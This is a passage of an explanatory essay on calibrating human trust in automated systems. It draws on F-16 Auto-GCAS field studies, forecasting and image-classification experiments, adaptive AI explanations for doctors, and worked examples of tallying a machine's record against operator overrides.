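The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots for whom the system had taken over at least once. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots in that first year had a healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware and gained trust from reliable performance, such as lives saved. Blaming hardware may have limited the loss of trust, because a faulty part can be replaced without casting doubt on the idea behind the system.

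Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had apparently never had the system take over, and they learned about it in other ways. Lyons describes a video of the system saving a student pilot as the tipping point. Pilots can also trigger a recovery themselves if they become disoriented. The Air Force had them practise this in training so they could feel the manoeuvre without nearly crashing.

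The study had no comparison group and many things changed at once, so it cannot show which change raised trust. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who remained may have liked the system more than those who left.

Pilots may also trust Auto GCAS too much. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin, its maker, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. Those rescues are a good reason to leave the system on, but a video of a rescue doesn't show pilots which crashes the system cannot prevent. By the third year, the arrows had become part of training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets with the aircraft's gun). If the arrows encouraged pilots to fly lower, the system may have rescued some pilots from risks they would not otherwise have taken.

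### When sharing experience deepens doubt

The stories that won over F-16 pilots were mostly about successes. In *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, Gao and Lee tested what happens when people see a mixture of successes and failures. They had 24 engineering students forecast demand over 75 rounds. In each round, a student made a forecast, chose one of two computer models, saw that model's forecast and settled on a final figure. After each round, half of the students also saw how well the model chosen by another user had done. This user was simulated and alternated between the two models.

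Gao and Lee measured how far students moved towards the model's forecast:

compliance = (|F − I| − |F − M|) / |M − I|

Here I is the student's initial forecast, M is the model's forecast and F is the student's final forecast. Students who keep their initial forecast score −1, and students who adopt the model's score 1. The average score was 0.3, which is what a student would get by starting at 100, seeing a model forecast of 140 and settling on 126.

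Sharing results lowered compliance, mainly in the first half of the experiment and when demand was changing sharply. Students most needed help when demand changed sharply, because their own forecasts were then only 71% accurate, compared with 82% when it changed smoothly. When a student chose the better model and the other user chose the worse one, the shared result exposed a failure. Students later told the researchers that these failures made them realise how wrong the models could be, even though they had also seen good forecasts.

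Neither the students' trust ratings nor the accuracy of their final forecasts changed significantly. Gao and Lee conclude that sharing may help people who trust a machine too much, but not those who trust it too little. The experiment was small, and a real colleague would probably not keep going back to the worse model.

Office talk could distort a machine's record in the same way. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 jobs right, and colleagues mention every failure but only one success in ten. A newcomer hears about 10 failures and 9 successes, and may conclude that the machine fails more than half the time. Publishing the full tally would correct this impression, as well as the opposite one that people might get from videos of successes.

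### Building up a record

An organisation can start a tally by running the machine in parallel, recording its answers without acting on them. Operators work as before, and someone later compares their answers and the machine's with the truth. Operators who prefer manual control can then see how well the machine performs, evidence they lack when distrust keeps them from using it.

Suppose an insurer does this for 300 yes-or-no decisions about whether a claim is fraudulent.

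| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 225 | 15 |
| Operator wrong | 45 | 15 |

The machine is right 270 times and the operator 240 times. They disagree on 60 claims, and the machine is right on 45 of them. An operator with no special reason to doubt the machine on a particular claim should therefore accept its answer.

The comparison is fair only if operators decide before they see the machine's answers and the insurer investigates unflagged claims as well as flagged ones. Even then, parallel running cannot show how operators will behave once the machine's answers count. They might check less carefully, for example.

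The insurer should keep scoring the machine's answers after it goes into use, including those that operators override. Suppose another 300 claims follow the same pattern, and operators override the machine on 40 of the 60 disagreements, picking those 40 more or less at random. The machine would have been right on 30 of those 40. Operators accept its other 260 answers, 20 of which are wrong.

If the insurer reviews only accepted answers, it will find 20 machine errors and miss the 30 good answers that operators rejected. The operators' doubt will then seem justified, although they made 250 right decisions and would have made 270 by accepting every answer. If the insurer also scored the overrides, it would see this, and it could give engineers the 10 cases in which the operator was right to object.

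Starting with low-stakes cases limits the harm from early failures, so operators can keep using the machine while they learn about it. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) describes the F-16 engineers' similar plan for flight tests, which was to simulate every run first, then begin flying with at least 4 seconds of spare reaction time. On selected runs, crews would cut this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping when they reached their comfort limit.

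Low-stakes cases should be ones where mistakes do little harm, not ones where the machine rarely makes any. If the insurer starts with the easiest claims, operators may learn to expect a success rate that will not last. Early failures can also have a lasting effect on trust. In Gao and Lee's forecasting experiment, two models were equally reliable overall, but trust in one of them averaged 4.9 out of 10 when it failed first and 6.6 when the other did.

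### Letting people adjust the output

Some operators will accept a machine sooner if they can change its output. In forecasting experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018, people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger changes made little difference, so people seemed to want some control over the result, but not necessarily much.

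That helps designers, because a tight limit also restricts the harm an adjustment can do. An operator who can move a forecast by at most five points cannot add more than five points of error. People who can adjust forecasts freely may lose much of the machine's advantage. Gao and Lee's students could adjust as much as they liked, and their accuracy rose from 77% to 86%. It would have reached 95% if they had always chosen the better model and adopted its forecast, so they got only half the possible gain.

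Letting people adjust an algorithm's output does not help them tell a good algorithm from a bad one. It improves results if the algorithm is better than its users, but it could also make them more willing to use a poor one.

### Do examples and warnings prepare new users?

Organisations often introduce a machine with examples of its work and a warning about its limits. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, people saw the chance of melanoma, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

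Before they started, one group saw examples in which the AI was confident, a second saw examples in which it was not, and a third saw one of each. A fourth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same. A fifth group saw no examples.

Whether the examples were encouraging or discouraging made no detectable difference. The warning about altered pictures had some effect on people's ratings of individual assessments, compared with seeing no examples, but no clear effect on their general trust in the system. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which assessments were right.

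Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases explained 30.6% of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, and the introduction added 3.2%. But they measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases they saw. Someone who rates every assessment at 70% will look well calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on another set where it is right 50% of the time, without noticing any difference. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is much closer to the 5.4% the introduction added.

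A general instruction to be sceptical may do slight harm. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images into two categories, first alone and later with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell to 45% and then recovered. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

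The researchers scored performance with d′, a measure of how well people tell two categories apart, on which 0 means guessing. The advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the cautious group and 0.89 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly on images where the advice was right, with d′ rising by about 1.4 in the cautious group and 1.5 in the other. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the cautious group and 0.68 in the other, so the instruction gave at most a little protection.

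General scepticism can backfire. About 80% of the advice in this experiment was right, so if a warning makes people reject five more pieces of advice at random, they will on average lose four right answers and avoid one wrong one.

### Adapting help to the user's trust

A machine could also encourage doubtful users and slow down trusting ones. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

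The trust ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust was below 5 saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why it might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Always showing supporting explanations did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate.

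A 10-second pause before the final answer gave people time to consider the advice, and it also reduced over-reliance among those with high trust. Showing doubtful users a false message that the AI was thinking, which was only meant to make it seem more careful, did not help.

The researchers repeated the test on science questions using a real language model, Llama 3.1. The table covers moments when a person's trust was low or high.

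| Result | Standard advice | Adapted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are better signs of calibration than a rise in trust would be, but they may overstate the overall benefit. The main experiments measured only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and they counted a person whose trust stayed low many times in the low-trust results.

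The method also cannot detect whether trust is too high or too low. A person who rates an excellent AI at 9 may be right, but will still see arguments against its answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual capability. In addition, few people at work would rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried to infer trust from each person's history with the AI, but their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the ratings people gave.

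### Repairing trust after a failure

A good final result may not repair the damage to trust from an earlier error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course, then either found the mistake in a rule book or had it caught by an AI. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

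People trusted the human adviser less after a mistake, even when an AI corrected it, and were less willing to use the same adviser again. The AI gained no measurable trust by catching the error. Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows that the process can recover, but also draws attention to the person who made the mistake. The study covered one short encounter with an AI that was always right, so it shows little about how a machine regains trust after its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which obvious errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it.

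Explaining a machine's errors can restore trust in it, but that trust may be unwarranted. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, unless they learned why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve it. An apology is an even weaker reason for trust, because the machine may be just as likely to fail again.

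Operators learn from a good explanation which cases to watch. F-16 pilots' trust was already very high in the third year of the field study, although a problem with nuisance activations had not yet been fixed. Lyons notes that the problem was understandable and predictable, and that pilots had some control over it. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that people lose less trust over a constant fault than over an unpredictable one.

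Once engineers have fixed a fault, they can demonstrate the repair on the kind of case that failed. Suppose a machine misreads 10% of invoices in foreign currencies but reads all others correctly. Without a repair, it would have only about a 4% chance of reading 30 foreign invoices in a row correctly, so a run of 30 is good evidence that the repair worked. If only one invoice in 20 is foreign, operators would have to watch about 600 invoices in normal use to see 30 foreign ones. A test on 30 foreign invoices could give them the same evidence in an afternoon, and would probably reveal an error if the repair had failed.
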